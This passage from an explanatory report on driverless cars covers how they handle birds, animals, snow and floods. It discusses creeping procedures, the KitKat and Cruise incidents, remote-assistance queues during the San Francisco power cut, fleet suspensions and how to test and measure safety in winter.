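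Familiarity with traffic probably explains part of the difference. *Experience with vehicles does not help birds avoid collisions* (2016) reports that birds that had repeatedly watched fast vehicles pass let them come closer than inexperienced birds did. According to National Geographic, a researcher named Legagneux timed 134 birds as they flew from in front of his car. DeVault and colleagues cite research showing that European birds' flight distance depended on the road's speed limit but not on the approaching car's speed. Gulls on a slow city street may therefore let any car come close, however gently it approaches.

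The mallard study comes closest to testing a standoff. Of the 62 ducks that stayed on the road long enough for the researchers to score them, 21 did not try to escape before the truck would have hit them. The driver had to brake for 17 of those 21, at marks 10 or 15 metres away. Another duck took off towards the braking truck and hit its windscreen at less than 10 km/h, apparently without serious injury.

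A flock's response is even harder to predict. *Social information affects Canada goose alert and escape responses to vehicle approach* concludes that geese react to an approaching vehicle partly based on what other geese are doing. One gull taking off might prompt the rest to follow, and a calm group might keep a nervous bird in place. But DeVault and colleagues found no clear effect of group size on when vultures fled.

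None of these experiments started with a car stopped a few metres from the birds, as a creep does. They make it plausible that some birds will leave, but they don't show how often creeping would work. They also suggest that creeping could become less effective with repetition, because gulls that repeatedly see cars creep forward and stop may learn to ignore them.

### Was the quiet motor to blame?

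The World Economic Forum and Bloomberg Businessweek linked the Boston gulls' calm to how quiet nuTonomy's electric cars were. Electric cars are quiet at low speed because they have no engine and their tyres make little noise. National Geographic reported in 2015 that these cars can surprise pedestrians, and that American regulators were proposing that the cars make an artificial sound below 18 miles per hour (29 km/h).

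The bird studies only weakly support the explanation. DeVault and colleagues used the gears to keep engine speed similar in every approach, and the vultures still fled at a greater distance from the faster truck, so they were probably responding mostly to what they saw. Guenin and colleagues also expect mallards to rely mainly on sight. McLeod and colleagues found that birds fled from a bus at 81 metres on average and from a car at 60, but a bus is bigger as well as louder, and most comparisons within a single species showed no significant difference. A noisier Renault might have moved some of the gulls, but it is just as likely that they were used to traffic.

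### Horns, sounds, lights and other options

The clear advantage of a horn over creeping is that the car stays where it is. But a horn can also startle a cyclist, wake people nearby, or send a cat under the nearest car. Guenin and colleagues timed how fast mallards escaped when a researcher jumped out of a hiding place and shouted. The ducks covered 3 metres in an average of one second. The test didn't use a horn, and the person may have mattered as much as the shout. In McLeod and colleagues' study, people on foot made birds flee from farther away than motor vehicles did in 14 of the 16 comparisons with a significant difference. A safety driver who steps out and walks towards the gulls may well be better at moving them than the car is.

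A continuous artificial sound is milder than a horn and also warns pedestrians. But birds would soon get used to it as part of the street noise, and making traffic louder has drawbacks. For example, white-crowned sparrows spent less time feeding when researchers exposed them to traffic noise, according to National Geographic's 2015 article.

Lights are hard to recommend at night. When Guenin and colleagues showed mallards videos of the approaching truck, 68% tried to flee from the daytime version and 32% from the night-time one, in which the lights stood out against the dark. On a real road, the ducks fled about equally often by day and by night. The researchers suggest that headlights that grow larger as they approach may look less threatening than a whole truck. Their truck also carried aircraft landing lights, so the result might differ with an ordinary car.

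Waiting keeps the gap between the car and the bird, and works if the bird leaves on its own. Driving round works whatever the animal does, but the planner has to choose it before the car creeps forward. A car with a turning radius of 5.5 metres needs about 6 metres of road to shift 2 metres sideways, so once it has crept to within 3 metres of a gull, it has to reverse before it can go round.

### A creeping procedure

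Suppose a car has stopped 5 metres from a gull on a street with no room to pass. A cautious procedure could run as follows, with limits chosen for illustration:

1. Start only if the sensors are clean, the software has ruled out a person in the lane, and the car has felt no bump. Every person and animal recently near the car must have a known position away from its wheels.
2. Move at no more than 1 metre per second, and half that on ice.
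3. Before and during the movement, check a strip of road half a metre wider than the car on each side.
4. Stop if anything enters the strip, if the gull comes towards the car, or if the software loses track of it. Stop too if someone approaches or bends down, or if a wheel meets unexpected resistance.
5. Cover no more than 2 metres in total, counted from the original stop.
6. End the attempt if the gull is still there after 20 seconds.
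7. Then back away and drive round if space has opened up, or ask for remote assistance.

The speed cap follows from the stopping distance. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car moving at 1 metre per second covers 0.3 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 3 metres per second squared adds 0.17 metres, for a total of about 0.5 metres. If ice limits braking to 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 0.5 metres to brake and 0.8 metres in total.

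| Speed | Stopping distance at 3 m/s² | Stopping distance at 1 m/s² (ice) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.3 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.8 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.3 m | 2.6 m |

Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 metres per second on ice more than triples the stopping distance. A 5% downhill gradient halves the braking available on the same ice, so a car creeping at 1 metre per second needs 1.3 metres to stop. On a 10% downhill gradient the car can't stop at all, so it should not creep.

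The total distance is limited because short creeps that each look harmless can add up. If the car could creep 1 metre, wait, and then start a new attempt, its bumper would reach the bird after five attempts.

Stopping 3 metres short also keeps the gull in view. Suppose the main lidar is 1.9 metres above the road, and the front edge of the bonnet is 2 metres ahead of it and 1 metre high. The bonnet then hides a 40-centimetre-tall gull within 1.3 metres of the bumper and a 25-centimetre-tall cat within 1.7 metres. Lower sensors can cover this area, but slush collects on them. The rest of the 3 metres allows for braking distance and for error in measuring the gap.

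### The cat on 16th Street

Of the steps in the procedure, the first would have mattered most when a Waymo killed KitKat, a corner shop's cat, in San Francisco's Mission District shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025. The car had stopped outside the shop for passengers and was driving off. Three days later, the company said that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", according to the neighbourhood news site Mission Local (2025).

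Footage from the shop's security camera, published that December, shows a longer sequence. The cat was under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car moved, according to a later article by Mission Local (2025). Witnesses said the cat had sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds before going under it. A woman crouched by the front of the car and tried to coax the cat out. She backed away a couple of feet, and within seconds the car drove off. A rear tyre hit the cat as the animal headed for the pavement.

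In *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (The New York Times, 2025), Waymo said it had left the woman out of its first statement to avoid suggesting that she was to blame. That may explain the omission, but not why the statement said the cat had darted under a car that was already leaving. The company's spokeswoman also confirmed that the cars have no sensors underneath, and said that human drivers can't see under their cars either. She said the car had pulled away once the pedestrian was out of its path.

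The comparison is fair for eyesight, but a driver who saw someone kneel and peer under the bumper would probably have asked what was wrong. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in vehicle technology, told The New York Times that the software probably couldn't interpret her crouching. She also had no quick way to alert the car, because the official channel for someone outside it was a QR code leading to a web page with contact details.

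Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that the cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that something out of sight still exists. That is too broad a claim about the technology, because tracking software can keep an object's last position after it disappears from view. Waymo's public account leaves unclear whether its software never detected the cat or detected it and then stopped tracking it.

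An engineer could address the problem by having the software mark the space under the car as occupied when an animal goes in, and keep it marked until a sensor detects the animal coming out. However, snow on a side camera might hide a cat going in, and the car would then move with the cat underneath. The car would also wait unnecessarily if the camera missed the cat leaving. A sensor under the car would resolve both cases if it were kept clean, which in winter would take heating or washing.

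A slow start also helps. If a car with 3 metres between its axles accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, a cat just behind the front wheel has about 2 seconds before the rear wheel reaches it. If the car levels off at 1 metre per second, the cat has more than 3 seconds.

### The Cruise car that moved off again

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped with a woman underneath it and then started moving again. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, reconstructed the event in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators.

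A human driver in a Nissan had first hit the woman as she crossed a San Francisco street against the signal, throwing her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then pulled forward at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h), dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Exponent traced this second movement to the software misjudging where the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the car's body hid all but the woman's raised leg from the lidars. The software therefore tracked her poorly, placed her beside the car and registered a side collision. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put, but after a side collision it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept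 the software from detecting this.

Cruise's software went wrong because it had the wrong position for the obstacle, not because it failed to identify it. After a collision, the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, which was the right level of caution.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, criticises the design more strongly than Exponent does. Exponent thought the car might have been unable to avoid hitting the woman even if it had reacted to the first crash. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes from the same data that braking when she entered the lane would have prevented contact. He also advises readers to assume that Cruise's reports present the company as favourably as possible.

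The two analyses agree about what followed. A side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. Two seconds after the car moved off, a front wheel spun because her body was resisting it. Two seconds later, the mismatch between the wheels' rotation made the software begin its final stop. Koopman notes that without that stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

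A creeping procedure would have limited the harm to the woman under Cruise's car but not prevented it. At 1 metre per second, with an immediate stop when the wheel slipped, the car would have dragged her about 2.5 metres instead of 6. The rule against moving at all after a bump would have protected her. The car was clearing the lane to reach a minimal risk condition, but it would have been safest for her if it had stayed where it stopped. Koopman's version of the rule requires the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car, to be unambiguous before the car moves. He considers a short wait for remote assistance justified even if the car blocks traffic.

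### When the animal can't leave

Creeping forward works only if the animal can and will move. An injured gull, a dog hit by another car, or a cat frozen with fear will stay where it is, and the car's approach may distress it further without clearing the road.

If an object stays put as the car creeps forward, the chance that it is an injured animal goes up, as it does when the object stays put while the car waits. Suppose a white lump has a 50% chance of being snow, a 45% chance of being a healthy gull and a 5% chance of being an injured one, and that four in five healthy gulls would leave as the car crept up. If the lump doesn't move, the chance of a healthy gull falls to 14%, while the chance of snow rises to 78% and that of an injured gull to 8%. Software that took the lack of movement as proof of snow would drive over an injured gull about one time in thirteen and a healthy one about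 one time in seven.

A closer view is sometimes enough to distinguish these cases. If it isn't, the car should stay where it is until someone has looked, because the lump could also be a person the first step of the procedure missed.

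## Calling for human help and suspending service in bad weather

When a car has crept as close as it safely can and the way is still blocked, it has to call a human operator for help. Remote assistance is usually quick if only a few cars need it. Storms and power cuts stop many cars at once, so a company also has to know when to take its fleet off the road.

### How a request works

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likens remote assistance to phoning a friend. Nobody watches the cars continuously, and agents respond only when a car sends a request, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Details vary between companies, but a request typically goes like this:

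1. The software can't choose a way forward with enough confidence, so it sends a request. The cause might be a construction zone, a traffic light without power, or a white lump that hasn't moved after the car crept towards it.
2. An agent in an operations centre sees live pictures from the car's cameras, usually beside a drawing of the objects and lanes the software has detected.
3. The agent confirms something (the junction is clear), corrects something (those are birds, or that lane is closed), or proposes a path, such as over the centre line and round a snowbank.
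4. The software checks the answer against its own sensor data. Waymo's cars can use the advice or reject it, and they keep doing the steering and braking themselves.

Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Sending an image and receiving an answer therefore adds 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4 to 7 metres. This delay is too long for emergency braking, but it hardly matters when a car has stopped for a gull, because the agent needs much longer than that to understand the scene.

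Letting the car reject a remote agent's advice protects people nearby from the agent's mistakes, since someone looking at a screen can overlook a child beside the bumper. But the car may also stay stuck if the agent says a lump is loose snow and the software still treats it as solid. The agent relies on the car's cameras too, so packed snow on a lens blocks the view for both the agent and the software.

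Among Waymo's agents, only the Event Response Team, a US group that handles crashes and other safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle as well as give advice, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. In the resulting report, his office argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs far more rigorous safeguards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver. Only Waymo reported using agents overseas, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of its agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The number of agents free when a stationary car needs advice can make a big difference, while an extra tenth of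 a second of signal delay in each direction makes little.

### When hundreds of cars ask at once

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, about 40 a minute. If each ride led to one request and each request took an agent 30 seconds, an average of 20 agents would be busy. Even if demand doubled in the evening, 30 would still be free, and almost every car would get an agent immediately.

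Suppose the power fails in one city while 800 of the cars are driving there. Twenty agents are busy helping cars in the other cities, which leaves 50 for this one. Each car reaches a dark traffic light after every two minutes of driving and sends a request for an agent to confirm that it may cross. An agent takes one minute to answer each request.

Together, the 50 agents can give 50 answers a minute. Each car that gets an answer then drives for two minutes, so only 100 cars are moving at any time. The agents are helping another 50, and the other 650 are waiting. A car that joins the back of this queue waits 13 minutes, drives for two, and joins it again.

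| Rule for asking | Agents free for the city | Cars waiting | Wait before an agent responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every dark light | 50 | 650 | 13 minutes |
| At every dark light | 100 | 500 | 5 minutes |
| At one dark light in ten | 50 | Almost none | A few seconds at most |

Doubling the number of agents still leaves most of the cars waiting. If the cars asked for help a tenth as often, all 800 would need only about 38 agents, and the queue would clear. The rates are invented, and a real queue would be worse because waiting cars also block the ones behind them.

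### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes asked a human agent to confirm before they crossed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came within a short time that a backlog formed, which delayed answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

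SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo operated only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the higher figure may count each stop, including repeat stops by the same car. People had to retrieve Waymos by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, one at the substation.

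The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City officials said at a hearing in March 2026 that one response had taken almost an hour. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road immediately. Waymo suspended service that evening, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in batches.

Outside experts first suspected that the power cut had taken down the mobile network and cut the cars off from their agents. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested that the cars might instead have rejected everything the agents proposed, or that the company might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's account supports the queue explanation, or at least that the queue was too long, but the mobile network did fail in places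 and may have made things worse. Philip Koopman told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars stand nose to tail and an agent answers the last one's request first, that car still can't move until the four in front do. A system that handles each car separately can't account for this. Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a way to prioritise urgent problems. It would not say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic. It also would not give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although two weeks earlier it had published worldwide figures for both.

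Waymo has also changed its view of when a car should wait for an answer. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that Allison Drutchas, a lawyer for the company, told a federal safety forum that the extra check had been counterproductive in the power cut. She said that at certain places and times the car should "trust its opinion and proceed" even without a reply.

This makes sense at a dark traffic light, because traffic law already covers what drivers must do there and the car can see whether others are giving way. It would be a bad rule for an unidentified lump in the snow, because neither traffic law nor an agent's silence helps the car identify the lump. A car that can't get an answer about the lump should look for somewhere to pull over, or back away if the road behind is clear.

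Under SAE J3016, a level 4 system can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system needs a person ready to take over. Smith argues that a car could be classed as level 3 if it stops in a live lane to wait for an agent when a human driver would not stop there. For years he has pushed for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Such a standard would be hard to meet on a street with snowbanks on both sides, where there may be nowhere to pull over.

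### The blocked ambulance in Austin

Early on a Sunday in March 2026, a Waymo arrived to pick up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs the incident from a bystander's video. About 30 seconds into the recording, a police officer arrived and scanned a QR code on the car with his phone, which connected him to Waymo's specialists. It took him about 30 seconds to get in, and nearly a minute more to switch off the automated driving and take the car to a nearby parking garage.

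Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance looked for another route, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences. The recovery was quick compared with the San Francisco power cut, but it depended on an officer who knew the procedure and happened to be nearby. In the video, a woman pleaded with the car to move and a man suggested getting into it, but neither could move it.

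San Francisco officials object to relying on police and firefighters in this way, and Waymo agreed at the hearing that the industry does it too much. This help would be even less reliable in a snowstorm. The police would already be busy with crashes, Waymo's roadside staff would have to drive through the same snow that stranded the cars, and an officer who took the wheel would still have to get the car out of a drift.

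A quick connection to an agent doesn't guarantee a quick solution either. Some robotaxis from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, got stuck in an area of Las Vegas blocked by police activity. Resolving the problem took about 10 minutes even with remote assistance, a Zoox executive told the forum at which Drutchas spoke.

### Suspending service before the roads close

The surest way to avoid a queue of stranded cars is to have few cars on the road when a storm arrives, which means suspending service based on a forecast. The decision resembles the stop rule for a single car. If having cars caught in the storm is five times as bad as pausing for the day, the company should pause whenever the chance of impassable streets is above 20%. It will then sometimes cancel rides on days when the streets stay passable. When the chance is just above 20%, this will happen almost four times out of five.

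Recalling a fleet also takes time. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars in a city. The longest current rides take another 20 minutes, the drive to a depot takes 25, and the depots together can take in five cars a minute, or 1,000 in 200 minutes. The last car could then be parked about four hours after the recall order. Sending half of the cars home in advance would cut this to under two and a half hours. Snow adds to the time, because a car that has to drive at half speed needs 50 minutes to reach the depot instead of 25.

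The company therefore has to decide while the forecast is still uncertain, and it needs to set thresholds beforehand. For snow, these could include the forecast rate of snowfall, the road temperature, and the grip that cars on the road are measuring. The company can also track requests for help. If they double within 15 minutes, something is probably wrong across the city, and the company can stop accepting new rides before its agents fall behind.

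Suspending service also requires a plan for passengers already in a car. A car that pulls over mid-trip can leave someone in deep snow far from shelter, so it should finish the ride if the route is still open or stop near a warm building. If it can do neither, the passenger is usually better off staying in the car. An electric car with 30 kilowatt-hours left and a heater that draws 3 kilowatts can keep the cabin warm for about 10 hours. The passenger also needs to be able to reach a person, but the same surge in requests that delays help for the car can block the passenger's call.

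### The San Francisco floods of November 2026

Waymo faced this decision twice in one week. On the morning of Wednesday 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across San Francisco. At around 10:20, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car blocked one of the few passable lanes, and that the woman who filmed it said this lane was the shallowest. Several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through the flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

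Waymo paused its Bay Area service at around 11, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced its fleet. Reducing the fleet was the right first step, but it left enough cars out to cause trouble. One passenger, Edward Frazer, posted at about 10:20 that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half on a trip across the city. The car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach support, which he thought was probably because too many people were calling. If he was right about the time, his car had set off into the storm about two hours before the pause.

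The cars had good reason to stop. A car can't easily measure the depth of muddy water, and firefighters rescued two people from cars stuck in another flooded part of the city that morning. But the Waymo on Oak Street caused trouble by staying in the lane that others needed. A human driver who was unwilling to go through the water would probably have tried to back up or get out of the way.

Waymo acted sooner before the next storm. On Sunday 22 November it announced that it would pause the Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday, citing forecasts of severe storms, very high tides and official safety advice. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that the city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. The announcement avoided a repeat of Wednesday's late decision, but the pause left customers without the service at the start of Thanksgiving week. Waymo's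 stated reasons included no numerical threshold, such as a depth of water or a rate of rainfall, so outsiders can't tell how bad a forecast has to be before it suspends service.

Snow usually gives more warning than a flash flood, but its effects last longer. A flooded street may drain within hours, whereas ploughed snow can narrow a street for weeks. Because a company can't wait until every street looks normal again, it has to decide before restarting which streets are wide enough, whether its cars can find their position among the snowbanks, and whether its staff could reach a car that got stuck.

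### Where driverless cars meet snow now

Denver is the first place where Waymo's public driverless service faces a very snowy winter. The service opened there on 1 September 2026 (Blyn, 2026, *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver*). In October, Waymo began testing cars in downtown Detroit with no one at the wheel (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). In late 2025, the company said its cars could handle freezing temperatures and that it was still working on getting them to drive in snow.

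Waymo is open in Denver but may not drive in every snowfall, because it can pause service there as it did in San Francisco. Denver usually gets its first snow in October, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no published account of how the cars performed in it or whether Waymo kept them running.

WJR's *Tesla Cybercabs Join Waymo in Detroit’s Robotaxi Race* (2026) reported in November that Tesla is also testing its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, on Detroit-area roads. Detroit could therefore allow a direct comparison of Tesla's cameras with Waymo's mix of cameras, lidar and radar on the same winter streets, but the comparison will be fair only if both companies report the days they kept their cars off the roads.

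Other companies have driven in snow for longer, but with a person on board who could take over. The Russian company Yandex tested cars in Moscow's snow in early 2018, and May Mobility started a shuttle service in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in 2022. Waymo plans to expand to Toronto next. Experts quoted in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) think the company can overcome the problems of snow but will need more training data and time.

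## Testing whether the car is both safe enough and able to keep moving

A company that wants to run driverless cars through a Denver or Toronto winter has to show that they rarely hit anything and rarely get stuck. It can improve either result while making the other worse, so every stage of testing should measure both.

### From the snow chamber to paying passengers

Testing should start where a failure harms nobody and end on public streets. Waymo uses a snow chamber, closed courses, simulation and road driving. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for test cars, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a company to test its cars under controlled conditions that imitate each operational design domain (the conditions a car is designed to drive in) as closely as practicable before driving in that domain on public roads.

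In a snow chamber, engineers blow artificial snow at the sensors and place targets at known distances, such as a model gull and a model crow at 10, 20 and 40 metres. They record how many lidar points each target returns, how quickly the sensor covers clog, and how long the heaters and wipers take to clear them. The chamber needs a strong fan to match the amount of snow that hits the front of a moving car. Machine-made snow is mostly small ice grains rather than branched flakes, so engineers should check the results against real snowfall.

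The next step is to corrupt sensor recordings on purpose and find out which faults the software detects. Simulation then covers combinations of conditions that a fleet might take decades to encounter. Five values each for friction, snowfall, flock size, lane width, the gap to the car behind and how readily the birds move give 5⁶ = 15,625 cases. If every simulated gull flies off when the car creeps forward, any creeping procedure will pass, so some gulls should stay put for the whole run.

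On a closed course, engineers can repeat the most important cases on real ice with dummy animals. They should measure the grip on the day of the test, since grip on ice varies widely. The dummies might include a gull that leaves after 20 seconds, a gull that never leaves, a dog lying flat, and a cat that a cable pulls under the stationary car. The car passes the test with the gull that never leaves if it finds a way around or calls for help within a set time, and it fails the test with the cat if it drives off while the cat is underneath.

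Supervised winter driving reveals situations that the engineers didn't think of. But when a safety driver takes over at the first sign of trouble, as happened in Boston, nobody sees what the car would have done. Engineers can estimate that by rerunning the recording in simulation. On an empty street, the driver could also leave the car in a standoff for a minute or two before stepping in. Otherwise the company will know how often its car stops for gulls without knowing how long it takes to get going again.

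The last stage is driverless service within narrow limits, such as 20 cars on ploughed streets in light snow. The company can then relax one limit at a time, which makes it easier to tell what caused any rise in collisions or stoppages. It can also tighten limits again, as Waymo did when it suspended its freeway rides in November 2026.

### Breaking the sensors on purpose

Davide Possenti and three colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano published free software for injecting faults in November 2026, which they describe in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. It has 94 routines, of which 41 alter camera pictures, 27 lidar scans and 26 radar scans. They sort the faults by cause:

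| Cause | Routines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 26 | An ageing lidar laser loses power |
| Environment | 34 | Snow or ice covers a sensor |
| Calibration | 9 | Vibration shifts a sensor out of position |
| Sensor software | 16 | Pictures arrive late or not at all |
| Several at once | 9 | A cracked lens lets in moisture |

Most faults come in four strengths, from mild to extreme, and the tester chooses when each fault starts and stops. The software labels every altered frame with the fault and its strength, so the tester can measure how quickly a car's self-checks detect the fault.

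The lidar snow routine weakens each echo by the same factor as the range equation described earlier, e^(−2αR), using a larger extinction coefficient α for heavier snow. It also deletes echoes from beyond 3.912/α metres. If α is 0.05 per metre, an object 30 metres away returns 5% of its normal echo, and everything beyond 78 metres disappears. Possenti and colleagues have not matched the four strengths to measured snowfall, so passing the "extreme" test doesn't prove a car can handle a particular storm. They advise testers to treat the results as evidence of how sensitive a system is, not as safety figures.

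In one lidar fault, called a freeze, the sensor keeps sending its last good scan. The routine changes only recorded data, so a tester needs a simulator to see how the fault affects braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, and slush covers its camera. Its lidar can detect a dog lying in the lane from 30 metres away, but freezes just before the dog comes into range.

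1. **Sensing.** The lidar repeats a scan of an empty lane.
2. **Detection.** The software finds the same objects at the same distances from the car every time.
3. **Tracking.** Because the car is moving, a parked van that always seems to be 20 metres ahead appears to be driving away at 30 km/h.
4. **Prediction.** The software expects the van to keep its distance.
5. **Planning.** The planner finds the lane clear and holds its speed.
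6. **Braking.** The car brakes only after the lidar recovers and the software detects the dog, with the usual half-second delay.

| Length of freeze | Distance left when the dog appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 m | Stops with 8 m to spare |
| 0.5 s | 26 m | Stops with 4 m to spare |
| 1 s | 22 m | Hits the dog at 3 km/h |
| 2 s | 13 m | Hits the dog at 21 km/h |

A related fault in the toolkit delays each scan by up to 0.8 seconds. With a 0.8-second delay, the car would stop with about 1.5 metres to spare, so a tester who tried only this fault would pass a car that fails with a longer freeze.

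A freeze can also prolong a standoff. If the last good scan contains a gull, the car will go on waiting after it has flown away. Possenti and colleagues recommend checking the time stamps and order of frames to catch such faults. The software can also check for identical scans, because random noise means that even a stationary lidar should never produce exactly the same scan twice.

The team also warns against relying too much on multiple sensors. Combining them works best when they fail independently, but slush can cover the camera and the lidar at the same time. The toolkit handles each kind of sensor separately, so a tester has to schedule both faults for the same moment to reproduce this.

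### What to count besides collisions

A car that never leaves the depot has no collisions, and a car that stops for every paper bag probably has few. Collision counts also miss events such as the 50-minute blockage by two Waymos that Motor1 described. A company should therefore publish them together with at least four other figures:

- **Needless stops**, meaning stops for something that a person reviewing the recording judges harmless.
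- **Blocked minutes**, the total time for which the car holds up other traffic.
- **Help requests**, including how many received a wrong answer.
- **Recovery time**, from the moment the car stops until it moves on, whoever gets it moving.

A remote agent's quick reply can be worse than a slow one if it is wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo illegally passed a school bus in Austin after a remote agent incorrectly told it that it could pass, according to a preliminary NTSB report cited by The Texas Tribune.

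The company should give each rate per mile and per snowy mile, meaning a mile with snow falling or lying on the road. It should also report how many snowy hours its cars spent parked, because if it keeps them in the depot during every serious storm, its snowy miles will all be easy ones.

Suppose two companies each report a million miles. Car A drove 20,000 of them in snow, and Car B drove 200,000. Apart from recovery time, the invented figures below are per 10,000 miles:

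| Measure | Car A | Car B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, all miles | 0.59 | 1.12 | A |
| Collisions, clear miles | 0.5 | 0.4 | B |
| Collisions, snowy miles | 5 | 4 | B |
| Needless stops, snowy miles | 300 | 100 | B |
| Average recovery time in snow | 30 seconds | 4 minutes | A |
| Blocked minutes, snowy miles | 150 | 400 | A |
| Help requests, snowy miles | 40 | 90 | A |

Car B has fewer collisions per mile than the other car in both kinds of weather, but its overall rate is nearly twice as high because it did ten times as much driving in snow. A regulator who looked only at the overall rate would think Car B was more dangerous.

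Car B also makes a third as many needless stops as Car A, but it takes eight times as long to get going again, so it blocks traffic for longer. On a street that ambulances use, slow recovery is the more urgent problem, and the company may be able to fix it by hiring more remote agents. Averages can also hide the worst cases. One 50-minute blockage adds as many minutes as a hundred half-minute ones, so the longest stops should be reported separately.

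Companies could improve most of these numbers by making the car less safe. They could program it to ignore small objects, which would reduce needless stops, or to act on a best guess when uncertain, which would reduce requests for help. Publishing the figures together makes this harder to hide, although a rise in collisions may take a long time to appear in the data.

### Why a few snowy miles prove little

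Suppose a car has a constant chance r of a collision in each snowy mile. The chance that it drives n snowy miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about e^(−rn) when r is small. This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If a car has had no collisions in n snowy miles, the 95% upper limit on its collision rate is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Snowy miles without a collision | The true rate could still be as high as |
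|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 miles |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 miles |
| 50,000 | 1 in 16,667 miles |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,333 miles |

Waymo has driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow. Even if that means 50,000 miles without a collision, it would not rule out a rate of one collision every 17,000 miles or so. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. If snow doubles their rate, which is the top of Waslander's estimate for bad-weather days, they have one every 250,000 miles. A self-driving car would need to drive 750,000 snowy miles without a police-reported crash to show with 95% confidence that it does at least as well. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day on 30 snowy days a year, would take two and a half winters to cover that distance. If the fleet had one crash along the way, the upper limit on its crash rate would be about 4.7 divided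 by the miles driven, so it would need nearly 1.2 million miles.

The formula makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats every mile as a separate trial under the same conditions. Ten thousand miles driven in one storm are weak evidence of how the car will perform in the next, which may bring wet snow instead of dry. New software also makes the older miles less relevant. If a safety driver was on board, engineers have to work out which takeovers prevented a collision, or they will credit the car with the driver's skill.

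Stoppages are much easier to measure because they are more common. If a car blocks traffic 20 times in 10,000 snowy miles, the true rate is probably between one stoppage per 320 miles and one per 820. That is precise enough for a company to notice a large improvement within one winter. The company can therefore learn fairly quickly whether its car keeps moving, but it needs simulation and closed-course tests to support any early claim that the car is safe.

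California requires a company to test for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before it can apply to deploy ordinary cars commercially, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must drive these miles throughout the ODD, but only a few thousand of them might be snowy. By the rule of three, 2,500 snowy miles without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as one every 833 miles.

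### What standards and laws ask of a stopped car

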